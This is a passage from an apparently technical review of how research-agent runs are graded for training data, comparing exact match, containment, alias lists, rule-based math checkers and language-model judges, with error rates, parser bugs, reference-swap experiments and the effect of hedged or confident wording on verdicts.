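The risk of accepting a wrong answer depends heavily on how the match is loosened, though. Ignoring capital letters or a final full stop rarely turns a wrong answer into an accepted one. Searching a longer text for the reference answer is riskier because the reference has more chances to appear by accident. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) reports this effect in reinforcement learning, where the reward depended partly on how many of the entities behind a question the agent had mentioned. Searching the whole trajectory for those entities gave high match rates to significantly more failed runs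 than searching only the agent's own thoughts. A filter that checks for containment should therefore search only the extracted answer, since the tool results may contain the reference on a page that the agent misread or ignored.

### Error rates on factual answers

The best current evidence comes from Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. They asked two language models to give only a concise answer to questions from three factual datasets (NQ-open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA). Two annotators judged 180 of the answers, and a third resolved disagreements. Excluding refusals and two unresolved answers left 141, of which 115 were correct and 26 incorrect.

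Feng and colleagues also tested the rules on longer answers from the EVOUNA dataset. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced this dataset, which was built from the output of five question-answering systems, including ChatGPT and Bing Chat. In this test, 384 answers had a human label of correct or incorrect, and the percentages are weighted to represent a larger sample of 998.

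| Rule | Concise answers: correct ones rejected | Concise answers: incorrect ones accepted | EVOUNA: correct ones rejected | EVOUNA: incorrect ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 48 of 115 (42%) | 0 of 26 | 82% | 1% |
| Containment | 19 of 115 (17%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 28% | 6% |

In both tests, as expected, containment accepts more than half of the correct answers that exact match rejects, but also a few more wrong ones. Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers in the first test, but that sample is too small to establish that it rarely accepts wrong answers, since a true false-positive rate of about 11% could still produce this result.

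Exact match probably does much worse on EVOUNA because most of its systems reply in sentences. The annotators also judged the facts without seeing the references, so some rejections are due to errors in the references. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers that EVOUNA marks as incorrect are factually correct.

For token F1, Feng and colleagues report average scores, not verdicts. Correct EVOUNA answers averaged 0.33 and incorrect ones 0.07. At most about half of the correct answers could therefore score above *DiffuPlan*'s threshold of 0.65, so it would reject about half of them or more.

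Wang and colleagues' own labels mostly record whether an answer agrees with the reference, so they are a better test of the string rule alone. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4 scored 61.8% under containment and 78.8% under human judgment. The gap was smaller on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, where it scored 82.1% under containment and 90.2% under human judgment.

An older study shows why exact match fails. Kamalloo and colleagues collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 models to 301 questions from NQ-open. Two annotators judged every answer without seeing the references, with a search engine to help them, and a third settled disagreements. They found 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. In about half of these (50.3%), the answer and the reference had the same meaning in different words. The largest groups within that half were:

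- answers with a few words added or dropped, such as "ordinary citizens" for "citizens" (11.4% of all 493)
- sentences that contained the reference (10.1%)
- other names for the same person or thing (9.3%)

Most of the other rejections had causes that a better string rule would not fix. List questions with incomplete reference answers accounted for 20.6%, differences in precision for 15.0%, and ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers for about 14%. An alias list is designed to handle alternative names, so it would have addressed fewer than one in ten rejections in this sample.

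The same study shows how strongly exact match depends on answer format. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match when given only the question, and 33.9% when its prompt also included 64 example questions with answers. By human judgement, its accuracy rose only from 71.4% to 75.8%, so most of the apparent improvement must have come from shorter answers in the expected form.

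Extracting the answer first helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, told 36 open models to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They extracted that part with a pattern and, for questions about a given text, scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two strings share in order. The resulting verdicts agreed with the correct labels on only 75.6% of answers to HotpotQA and 67.0% of answers to CoQA. (The labels came from a language-model judge, which agreed with people 97.5% of the time on a sample.)

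They also separated extraction failures from matching failures. On the four datasets of this kind, the string rule underestimated the accuracy of Llama-3 1B, a small model, by 23.9 percentage points, and 18.1 of those points came from replies where the pattern extracted nothing. The much larger Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly, but the rule underestimated its accuracy by 28.7 points because the extracted answers were often too wordy to match. A developer who sees many rejections should therefore check which step is failing before changing the rule.

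### How alias lists go wrong

Si and colleagues tested alias lists on a larger scale. They looked up each reference answer in Freebase and, when they found an entry, added all of its aliases. On Natural Questions, this raised the average number of acceptable answers per question from 1.7 to 13.0, and the same model's exact-match score rose from 34.9% to 36.4%. On SQuAD, a set of questions written about Wikipedia paragraphs, the score rose from 18.9% to 19.6%. On TriviaQA, where 93% of the answers are named entities, it rose from 49.9% to 54.7% with aliases taken from Wikipedia, but only about half as much with Freebase aliases.

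The added aliases caused few false positives. Si and colleagues read 50 newly accepted answers from each of the three datasets and judged 145 of the 150 correct and two wrong. The other three were debatable or belonged to faulty questions. In one debatable case, the reference answer to who sang "Tell Me Something Good" was "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and the model answered "Rufus", the name of Khan's band.

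Aliases were much less reliable in longer text. To create more training examples, Si and colleagues also searched Wikipedia passages for the aliases and assumed that any passage containing one answered the question. Of 50 such examples from SQuAD, 16 were wrong. In one, the question asked how many phyla a study had reclassified. The reference answer was "3", and its alias "III" matched part of the name of a plant classification system. Long alias lists are therefore safer when a short extracted answer must match an alias exactly than when a text only has to contain one.

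An alias can be wrong because it is too broad. For a question about the French city where a torch relay started, the list gave "France" as an alias of "Paris". An alias can also name the right thing but not answer the question. When a SQuAD question asked for the nickname of Everton football club, the reference was "the people's club", but the list would also accept "Everton F. C.".

Shared names are harder to detect. President George H. W. Bush signed the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990, and a list of his aliases would reasonably include "George Bush". An agent that wrongly attributes the law to his son could also answer "George Bush" and pass. Removing the alias would reject agents that used it to mean the father, so the developer has to choose between the two errors or require a fuller name. Looking up aliases by name can also return the wrong entity. If the reference answer is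 the planet Mercury, a search for "Mercury" may return the chemical element and add its aliases instead.

Many reference answers have no aliases to add. Si and colleagues found aliases for 88% of the original answers in TriviaQA, 72% in Natural Questions and only 32% in SQuAD. Kamalloo and colleagues note that databases of entities rarely cover numbers or common phrases, and that an entry may be spelled differently from the reference answer. Neither team measured whether coverage depends on how well known an entity is, but a minor official or a village is less likely than a film star to have an entry with every spelling of the name. Alias lists may therefore help least on the obscure subjects that research agents are often asked about.

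A failed match is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. *SearchArt* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, treats string matching as inconclusive when aliases, paraphrases or other languages are involved, and uses a judge to decide those cases.

### Rule checkers in mathematics and science

Researchers have studied rule-based checkers most closely in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets and one broader dataset that includes physics and finance. They used GPT-4o's judgements of whether each answer was correct as the ground truth, and these agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000. In the table, recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, or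 1 minus the false-negative rate.

| Checker | Precision, mathematics | Recall, mathematics (mean of four datasets) | Precision, general science | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mainly string matching) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math (interprets formulas) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face (interprets formulas) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

Like exact match on factual answers, the checkers seldom accept a wrong answer but reject many correct ones. The rates don't transfer to names and dates, because a program can calculate that 1/2 equals 0.5 but not that Bombay is Mumbai. Even in mathematics, the checkers miss equivalences that depend on context, such as π/4 and 45° for an angle. Recall is much lower in general science, which suggests that rules reject more correct answers when the answers vary more in form.

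In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of such errors in reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. This is a share of rejected responses rather than of all correct responses, so it is not a false-negative rate.

Small details of a checker's code can matter as much as the type of rule it applies. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote mathematical reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. With the default settings of Math-Verify, the Hugging Face checker, white space and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and a final full stop was often enough to cause a rejection. Two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on about half of the answer pairs, so a report that a filter used the library is incomplete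 without the configuration.

Another of the four returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites because it could not parse them. A filter that treats parsing failures as rejections would discard those runs even though their answers are correct, so it should log these failures separately.

The same checker allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which is 1 at 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when the reference was smaller. Relative margins are riskier still for dates. Haas and colleagues allow about 1% on most measurements, but a string rule that applied the same margin to a reference of 1962 would accept any year from 1943 to 1981. A rule therefore has to recognise a year as a date before it applies any numeric tolerance.

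## Using a language model as judge: what it sees and where it errs

A judge can accept "Bombay" for "Mumbai" without an alias list because it compares meanings instead of characters. But it makes mistakes that string rules never make. It may follow an agent's faulty reasoning, phrase its verdict in a way that the software parses incorrectly, or rely on what it learned in training instead of the reference answer.

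### The steps of a judge call

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, a test of small open models as judges, divide a judge call into three steps. Software puts the question *q*, the reference *g* and the response *r* into a prompt. The judge generates text, up to a limit of *B* tokens (words or parts of words). A parser, which is ordinary code, then turns that text into a verdict:

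verdict = parse(generate(prompt(*q*, *g*, *r*), *B*))

The verdict is "correct", "incorrect" or, if the parser recognises neither, "undefined". Any of the three steps can fail on its own, so an error rate describes the whole chain, not just the model. A recipe that names only "GPT-4o as judge" omits the prompt, the token limit and the parser.

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and each model made 64,824 judgements per setting. The tasks were mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions on science and general reasoning. The results show how judge calls fail, but the error rates may not apply to answers that are names or dates.

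### What the judge receives

Some developers give the judge the agent's whole reply, and others give only the extracted answer. The agent's arguments in a whole reply can mislead the judge. On GSM-Plus, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B judged 96.0% of solutions correctly when it had to answer in one word, but only 85.5% when it could reason at length. Laddha and colleagues found that the errors after long reasoning were concentrated on solutions with partly sound steps and a wrong final answer. The judge had followed the plausible steps instead of checking the answer.

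A research agent's final message may argue plausibly for the wrong person. Giving the judge only the extracted answer removes that argument, but it also removes any hedge that the grading rule depends on.

A judge that reads the whole reply needs an instruction about which part to grade. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied whether small models abandon right answers when a user objects. They told their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, to grade only the model's final answer. A string search accepts a reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" because it contains the right answer, Mars, even though the model has switched to Venus. The judge and the string search disagreed on 134 of 772 replies from one model and 170 of 792 from the other. Aamir and Bin Adil read a sample of the verdicts but did not compare the judge with a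 full set of human labels, so some of these disagreements may be the judge's errors.

### How instructions and reasoning change the verdict

The instruction can make a judge more lenient or more severe without changing the definition of a correct answer. Laddha and colleagues added six role descriptions to the prompt. The lenient one, which asked for partial credit and tolerance of minor errors, reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6% because the model began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The strict one reduced Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned before answering, because it began to reject correct solutions. The role hardly affected Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy with one-word verdicts stayed within 0.08 percentage points across all six.

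OpenResearcher's benchmark prompt tells the judge to answer no if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity. These results suggest that such an instruction could cause many extra rejections with one judge and almost none with another, so developers need to retest the prompt when they change the judge.

Letting the judge reason first has mixed effects. Of the 13 models that Laddha and colleagues tested both ways, 8 were more accurate on mathematics with one-word verdicts, and 8 were more accurate on general questions with longer reasoning. On WinoGrande, for example, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%. Reasoning may also help a judge check whether two names refer to the same person, but none of these tasks tested that.

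### When the parser misreads the verdict

Aamir and Bin Adil describe a parser error that made almost every answer look correct. In a pilot run, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered questions from TriviaQA, and the judge could return CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The software counted 190 verdicts of CORRECT, 10 of RETRACTED and none of INCORRECT or UNCLEAR. It also reported 100% accuracy for the model's first answers.

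This was implausible for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which later answered only 46.6% of a pool of 300 questions correctly. Aamir and Bin Adil had also read transcripts in which the model gave wrong answers. The parser searched for "CORRECT" first and found it inside "INCORRECT". They fixed this by matching whole words and testing for "INCORRECT" first.

In a trajectory filter, the same bug would accept every run that the judge had marked incorrect. The training data would be almost unfiltered, even though the judge had graded the runs properly. Aamir and Bin Adil noticed the bug because one verdict never occurred, and they recommend checking for impossible counts like this before trusting any labels. They had saved the transcripts, so they only needed to repeat the grading, which took minutes. A developer who also saves the judge's raw text can rerun the parser alone.

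The SimpleQA prompt could cause a different parsing error. The version reprinted in *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes instructions to reply with CORRECT, INCORRECT or NOT ATTEMPTED and, a few lines later, to return only the letter A, B or C. If the judge replies with the words and the parser takes the first A, B or C it finds, "CORRECT" and "INCORRECT" are both read as C (not attempted), and "NOT ATTEMPTED" is read as A (correct). The filter would then keep only the refusals.

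The parser in *SLMJURY* tries six patterns in order. It looks for a verdict in a box, then in bold type, then after a label such as "verdict:", then as a single word at the start, and then in a set phrase such as "the solution is". If all of these fail, it uses the last occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. This last step does not confuse "incorrect" with "correct", but it would count "not correct" as correct.

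A judge sometimes gives no readable verdict. This happened in about 6% of Llama-3.2-1B's one-word judgements, compared with less than 0.2% for the best judges. Models that always reason before answering used up a ten-token limit before they reached a verdict, so Laddha and colleagues tested them only with the longer limit. A filter that treats a missing verdict as a rejection could discard every run if the token limit is too low.

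### Error rates on factual answers

Judges often agree with people on 97% or more of short answers, but agreement rates do not separate false positives from false negatives. Lee and colleagues measured the two separately. They mainly studied how judges respond to altered references, but they also tested each judge with the datasets' original references.

The questions came from four datasets: NQ-Open (search queries), PopQA (facts about entities), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that may change over time). Each question had two responses, one with the reference answer and one with a plausible wrong answer written by GPT-5. The judges graded both with the SimpleQA prompt. Human annotators had checked that each response had the right label.

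The table shows the lowest and highest error rates across the four datasets, calculated from the accuracies that Lee and colleagues report for each combination of reference and response.

| Judge | Right answers rejected | Plausible wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0–0.5% | 0–1.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 0–0.7% | 1.1–2.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1–1.3% | 0.6–5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9–5.3% | 0.4–1.0% |
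| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3–3.5% | 1.0–12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0–0.6% | 7.7–30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1–1.3% | 26.1–53.5% |

Most of these judges seldom reject a right answer, but they differ widely in how often they accept a wrong one. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted more wrong answers than Qwen2.5-7B on every dataset. On NQ-Open, Qwen2.5-72B accepted about 12% of the wrong answers that Lee and colleagues had drawn at random from other questions, although such answers are usually easy to spot.

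On these figures, *VSearcher*'s judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is much more likely to let wrong runs into the training data, while GPT-4o, the judge in several other recipes, is more likely to discard right ones. *VSearcher* uses a different prompt, though, so its error rate may differ.

These rates probably underestimate the errors on real trajectories. The responses were clean prose that confidently stated one answer, whereas a research agent may give a partial answer, discuss several candidates or hedge. But SciQ may exaggerate the false positives, because some of its questions are loosely worded. One asks what Iceland is "made up of a series of", with "volcanoes" as the reference and "glaciers" as the wrong answer. A judge that follows the SimpleQA prompt should still reject an answer that contradicts the reference.

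### Error rates in mathematics and multiple choice

For the three most accurate judges in *SLMJURY*, 60–65% of errors were false positives. Laddha and colleagues consider this consistent with judges tending to accept by default. The percentage is a share of errors, so it does not measure how often these judges accept a wrong answer.

The share of a judge's errors that are false positives does not determine its false-positive rate, which also depends on how many of the answers were wrong. Suppose a judge makes 105 errors in 1,000 verdicts, about as many as these judges made, and 63 of the errors (60%) are false positives. If 800 of the answers were correct, the judge accepted 63 of the 200 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 31.5%. If 500 were correct, it accepted 63 of the 500 wrong ones, a rate of 12.6%.

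The labels may also inflate the false positive count. A program labeled each solution by extracting its final answer, and it marked the solution incorrect if it could not find one. If the program missed a correct answer, a judge's decision to accept that solution would be counted as a false positive.

The scores suggest that this happened fairly often. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, all three judges scored between 79.3% and 79.6%. Different models would be unlikely to score so similarly without a shared cause, such as wrong labels. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of common-sense questions, but the judges had the correct answer in their prompts.

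### Judging reports without a reference answer

Some recipes also ask a judge to assess the agent's process or its full report, for which there is usually no short reference answer. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges detect flaws in them. They used a language model to insert one specific flaw into each of a set of trajectories and reports from research agents, and had two annotators confirm that the flaw was present in the altered version and absent from the original. The judge scored the two versions separately and passed if it scored the original strictly higher.

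The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed on 47.5% of the 200 pairs of reports. GPT-5.4 passed on 38.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 35.0%. A tie counted as a failure, so these scores are not directly comparable with the 50% expected from random guessing. Many of the failures may have been ties, for example because one altered passage was too little to change the rating of a report several pages long.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 32.5% to 56.9% when it scored reports passage by passage, with separate ratings for qualities such as relevance and faithfulness to the evidence. That was the highest result on reports among the four judges that Wang, He and colleagues tested this way.

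The results were similar for flaws inside the trajectory. When scoring the whole trajectory, the best judges detected 45.7% of reasoning flaws and 54.5% of tool-use flaws. A judge used to remove badly conducted runs, as in recipes such as *OpenSearch-VL*, may therefore miss many of them.

The figures from *Time to REFLECT* don't measure how often a judge wrongly accepts or rejects short answers. They involve no reference answer, and a wrong preference between two reports is neither a false positive nor a false negative.

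### When the reference contradicts what the judge learned

If NVIDIA's defence of small judges is right, a judge with a reference answer doesn't need to know the answer. Lee and colleagues tested this argument by replacing the reference with a different answer and checking whether judges still graded by the replacement.

Each test item consists of a question, its original reference, a swapped reference, and one response that agrees with each. This gives four combinations, and a judge that grades by the reference should accept the two in which the response matches it:

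| | Response gives the original answer | Response gives the swapped answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference | Accept | Reject |
| Swapped reference | Reject | Accept |

Lee and colleagues got the swapped answers from two main sources. For a random swap, they took an answer of the same type from another question in the dataset. For a question about who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, in this case the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The researchers kept only swaps that contradicted what the judges would have answered.

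Thirteen judges graded up to 1,000 questions from each of the four datasets. The table shows the accuracy of seven judges on SciQ, where the effect was largest for most models. Each cell lists accuracy with the original reference first, then with the swapped one.

| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
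| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% → 58.3% | 97.3% → 86.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% → 56.7% | 98.7% → 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |

Half of the responses match the swapped reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. GPT-4o nearly did this after random swaps, accepting only 14.0% of the responses that matched the swapped reference and rejecting 85.5% of those that gave the original answer. Llama-3.3-70B scored below 50% because it also often accepted the original answer when the reference contradicted it.

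Reasoning models generally did better. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points on the random swaps, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. But the reasoning version of the smaller Qwen3-4B lost 40.0 points, only slightly less than the ordinary version's 44.3. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the newest judge in the experiment, so the results do not show how later models behave.

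### Which mistake the judges make

Lee and colleagues emphasise that judges reject answers that match the reference they were given, which is the main failure after random swaps. On NQ-Open, nine of the 13 judges made this mistake more often than they accepted the original answer when the reference contradicted it.

The pattern reverses after plausible swaps. Ten of the 13 judges erred more often by accepting the original answer than by rejecting an answer that matched the reference. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 26.6% of the original answers but rejected only 0.7% of the matching ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were among the exceptions. They still rejected 28.8% and 19.3% of the matching answers.

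The plausible swaps are the better guide to how a judge errs on training data, because a wrong reference answer is more likely to be another goalkeeper than someone who has never played football. Random swaps show how badly a judge can fail, but a developer would rarely find such an absurd reference in training data.

### Evidence that the judge's own knowledge is the cause

Lee and colleagues tested whether the judges were simply bad at following the instruction to compare two answers. They selected questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the dataset's reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. The difference in accuracy between the original and new references almost disappeared. They conclude that judges can do the comparison when the reference agrees with what the judges learned in training.

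In this test, the judge graded about as accurately with the original reference, which differed from its own answer, as it did with its own answer as the reference. Disagreement with the reference therefore doesn't always cause errors. Many of these disagreements may have been mild, such as "secularism" where the dataset has "separationism", and the judge may not have been confident in its own answer.

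Lee and colleagues replaced the person named in a reference answer with someone either very famous or very obscure, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The judges' accuracy fell much further with famous names, presumably because these were more likely to contradict facts the judges had learned, as when Dwayne Johnson was given as the actor who played the Elephant Man. Judges also did worse on questions whose answers never change than on those whose answers change quickly.

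Lee and colleagues hold that the judge's task is to grade by the reference it receives. One could object that a judge might be right to distrust an absurd reference. The standard prompt does not say what to do if the reference looks wrong, and a person given the same instructions might also hesitate. The team therefore tested whether clearer instructions would help.

### Why better prompts did not solve the problem

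Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. One told it to use only the reference and ignore its own knowledge. Another added graded examples with swapped references. The other two asked it to reason before answering, either once or several times with a majority vote. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the reference was swapped.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
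|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Use only the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Graded examples | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reasoning with a vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The explicit instruction always reduced the fall, but most of it remained. On these two datasets, reasoning made the results for random swaps worse. In one example, the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* was "Bing Russell", and the response agreed with it. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong, recalled the correct answer and rejected the response. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and GPT-4o had overruled the reference in all of them.

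Reasoning helped more with plausible swaps. On PopQA and FreshQA, it reduced the fall from 10.9 and 8.4 points to about 2. Developers are likely to meet this kind of conflict, so asking GPT-4o to reason is worth trying, although it did not remove the problem on SciQ. Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning judges on examples of such conflicts but did not test this.

### What a surprising reference does to the filter

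A judge can't distinguish a wrong reference from a correct one that contradicts its training data. For example, if a company replaced its well-known chief executive after the judge's training data ended, a reference naming the new one would look the same to the judge as a plausible error.

The rates for plausible swaps on NQ-Open give a rough idea of the consequences for a hypothetical set of 100 trajectories on questions with surprising reference answers. In this set, 60 trajectories end in the reference answer and 40 in the answer the judge expects. We assume that one of the two answers is right in each case.

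| Judge | Kept runs with the reference answer | Kept runs with the expected answer | Correct share of kept runs if the reference is right | Correct share if the reference is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 1 | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 1 | 97% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60 | 11 | 85% | 15% |

If the reference is right, GPT-5 accepts almost exactly the runs the developer wants. GPT-4o produces an almost equally clean set but discards 17 of the 60 correct runs. Those losses may be concentrated in certain questions. If a judge rejects a reference answer once, it may reject it in all 16 attempts at that question. The question would then disappear from the training data and seem too hard for the teacher. Qwen2.5-72B keeps the correct runs but also accepts 11 with the outdated answer.

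If the reference is wrong, GPT-5's reliability becomes a disadvantage, because nearly all the runs it keeps repeat the error. The difference between GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-72B is greater if the teacher usually finds the right answer. Suppose 5 runs repeat the reference's error and 95 give the right answer. GPT-5 would keep about 8 runs, of which 3 are right, while Qwen2.5-72B would keep about 30, of which 25 are right.

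Qwen2.5-72B overrules correct references as well as wrong ones, so it isn't a good way to handle reference errors. Developers can't tell from a verdict whether the overruled reference was wrong, so they have to find wrong references separately.

The overall effect of these errors depends on how often the reference conflicts with what the judge model has learned. Research agents often answer questions about obscure people and places, and the test with famous and obscure names suggests that judges follow the reference more often for obscure ones. The risk is greater for well-known facts that have recently changed and for popular misconceptions.

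It may also be greater if the teacher and the judge are the same model, as in NVIDIA's code. When such a teacher skips the research and answers from memory, its guess is likely to match the answer the judge would give. A judge that overrules the reference would then tend to accept runs in which the answer did not come from search.

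## How confident or hesitant wording changes a judge's verdict

Judges reject hesitant answers more often, even correct ones, but adding words of certainty usually makes acceptance slightly less likely. An explanation helps an answer pass more than insistent wording does.

"Confident" can mean several things. Suppose the reference answer is "Lindau". An agent could reply:

- "It is definitely Lindau" (words of certainty)
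- "It is probably Lindau" (words of doubt)
- "Lindau, because the trade register lists her workshop there" (an explanation)
- "I have checked every source and completed the task. Lindau." (a claim that the task is done)

All four replies give the same answer, so a judge that only compares the answer with the reference should accept them all unless the grading rule excludes hedged answers.

### How EMBER varied the wording

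*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that changes the wording around an answer but not the answer itself. EMBER uses the 20 phrases of certainty and the 20 phrases of doubt that language models used most often, sampled in proportion to their frequency. The most common were "I am confident" for certainty and "I'm not sure" for doubt.

The question-answering part uses 2,000 human-labelled answers by GPT-4 and Bing Chat from the EVOUNA dataset. GPT-4o rewrote each answer once with a phrase of certainty and once with a phrase of doubt. Annotators checked the rewrites and corrected about 2% of them. Each judge received the question, the reference and one version of the answer, and replied only yes or no.

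The five judges were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3. These models are old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, though several of the recipes for research agents still use GPT-4o.

The benchmark's main measure is the verdict switch rate, which compares each reworded answer with its neutral version:

switch rate = (right verdicts that became wrong + wrong verdicts that became right) / all answers

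This counts changes in both directions, so it shows how sensitive a judge is but not whether the wording helped or hurt the answer.

### Results with a reference answer

The table shows the error rates on GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were correct and 156 incorrect.

| Judge | Correct rejected: neutral | With certainty | With doubt | Incorrect accepted: neutral | With certainty | With doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
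| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.2% | 5.6% | 8.2% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17.4% | 22.1% | 22.6% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 8.8% | 26.3% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

Hesitant wording made every judge reject more correct answers. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4-turbo each switched 4.2% of their verdicts on these answers, while GPT-3.5-turbo switched 8.8%, GPT-4o 19.8% and Llama-3-8B 47.4%. On Bing Chat's correct answers, GPT-4o switched only 9.0%.

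Words of certainty had a smaller effect, with switch rates of 1.2% to 7.3% on GPT-4's correct answers. No judge accepted more of GPT-4's wrong answers when they sounded certain, and three accepted at least five percentage points fewer. On Bing Chat's 153 wrong answers, two judges accepted one or two more.

Doubt also reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, but it does more harm than good when most answers are correct. If all 1,000 of GPT-4's answers had expressed doubt, GPT-4o would have rejected about 160 more correct answers and only 10 more wrong ones. Rejecting correct answers is already the more common error in some settings. Feng and colleagues found that judging a set of 624 factual answers against references produced 66 errors that were too strict and 5 that were too lenient, mostly because the references were incomplete.

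*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favoured answers with these phrases, but this seems to come from a mistake in the paper's main table. Combining the paper's separate results for Natural Questions and TriviaQA gives the same numbers, but with the figures for correct and incorrect answers swapped. The table above uses the corrected order, in which GPT-4-turbo follows the general pattern.

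Some of the extra rejections may be reasonable. "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" and "I don't know" together make up about a fifth of the doubtful phrases, and a judge could read them as a refusal or even a denial. The judge's prompt contained no rule for such cases. But people doing the same task largely ignored the doubtful phrases. Three groups of three people each graded 100 answers, with one wording per group, and their verdicts matched the labels 87.3% of the time for neutral and certain answers and 87.0% for doubtful ones.

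The researchers also tested two changes to the prompt with Llama-3-70B as the judge. Under the standard prompt, phrases expressing doubt lowered its accuracy on GPT-4's correct answers by 3.0 points. The drop was 4.3 points when the prompt warned that such phrases "may be deceiving", and 13.6 points when it asked the judge to reason first. Developers who add reasoning to a judge should therefore check whether it rejects more correct answers that are hedged.

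### Results when judges choose between two outputs

EMBER's instruction-following part has no reference answers. For each of 823 instructions, the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect output, both written by GPT-4o. Each output was neutral or contained a phrase expressing certainty or doubt, which gave nine combinations. The judge saw each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The table shows how often the judge chose the correct output in five of these combinations.

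| Judge | Both neutral | Correct one certain | Correct one doubtful | Incorrect one certain | Correct one doubtful, incorrect one certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% | 84.1% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% | 90.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% | 81.7% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 93.9% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 95.1% | 90.3% |

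All five judges preferred neutral wording to words of certainty, so they did not simply favor confidence. A correct output that expressed doubt won more often against an incorrect output that sounded certain than against a neutral incorrect one. Judges did prefer certainty to doubt, so an experiment without a neutral version could easily make it seem that they reward confidence.

Judges may score confident answers lower partly because the answers are clumsily worded. One of the benchmark's examples reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", and a judge might be responding to the awkward phrasing rather than the confident tone.

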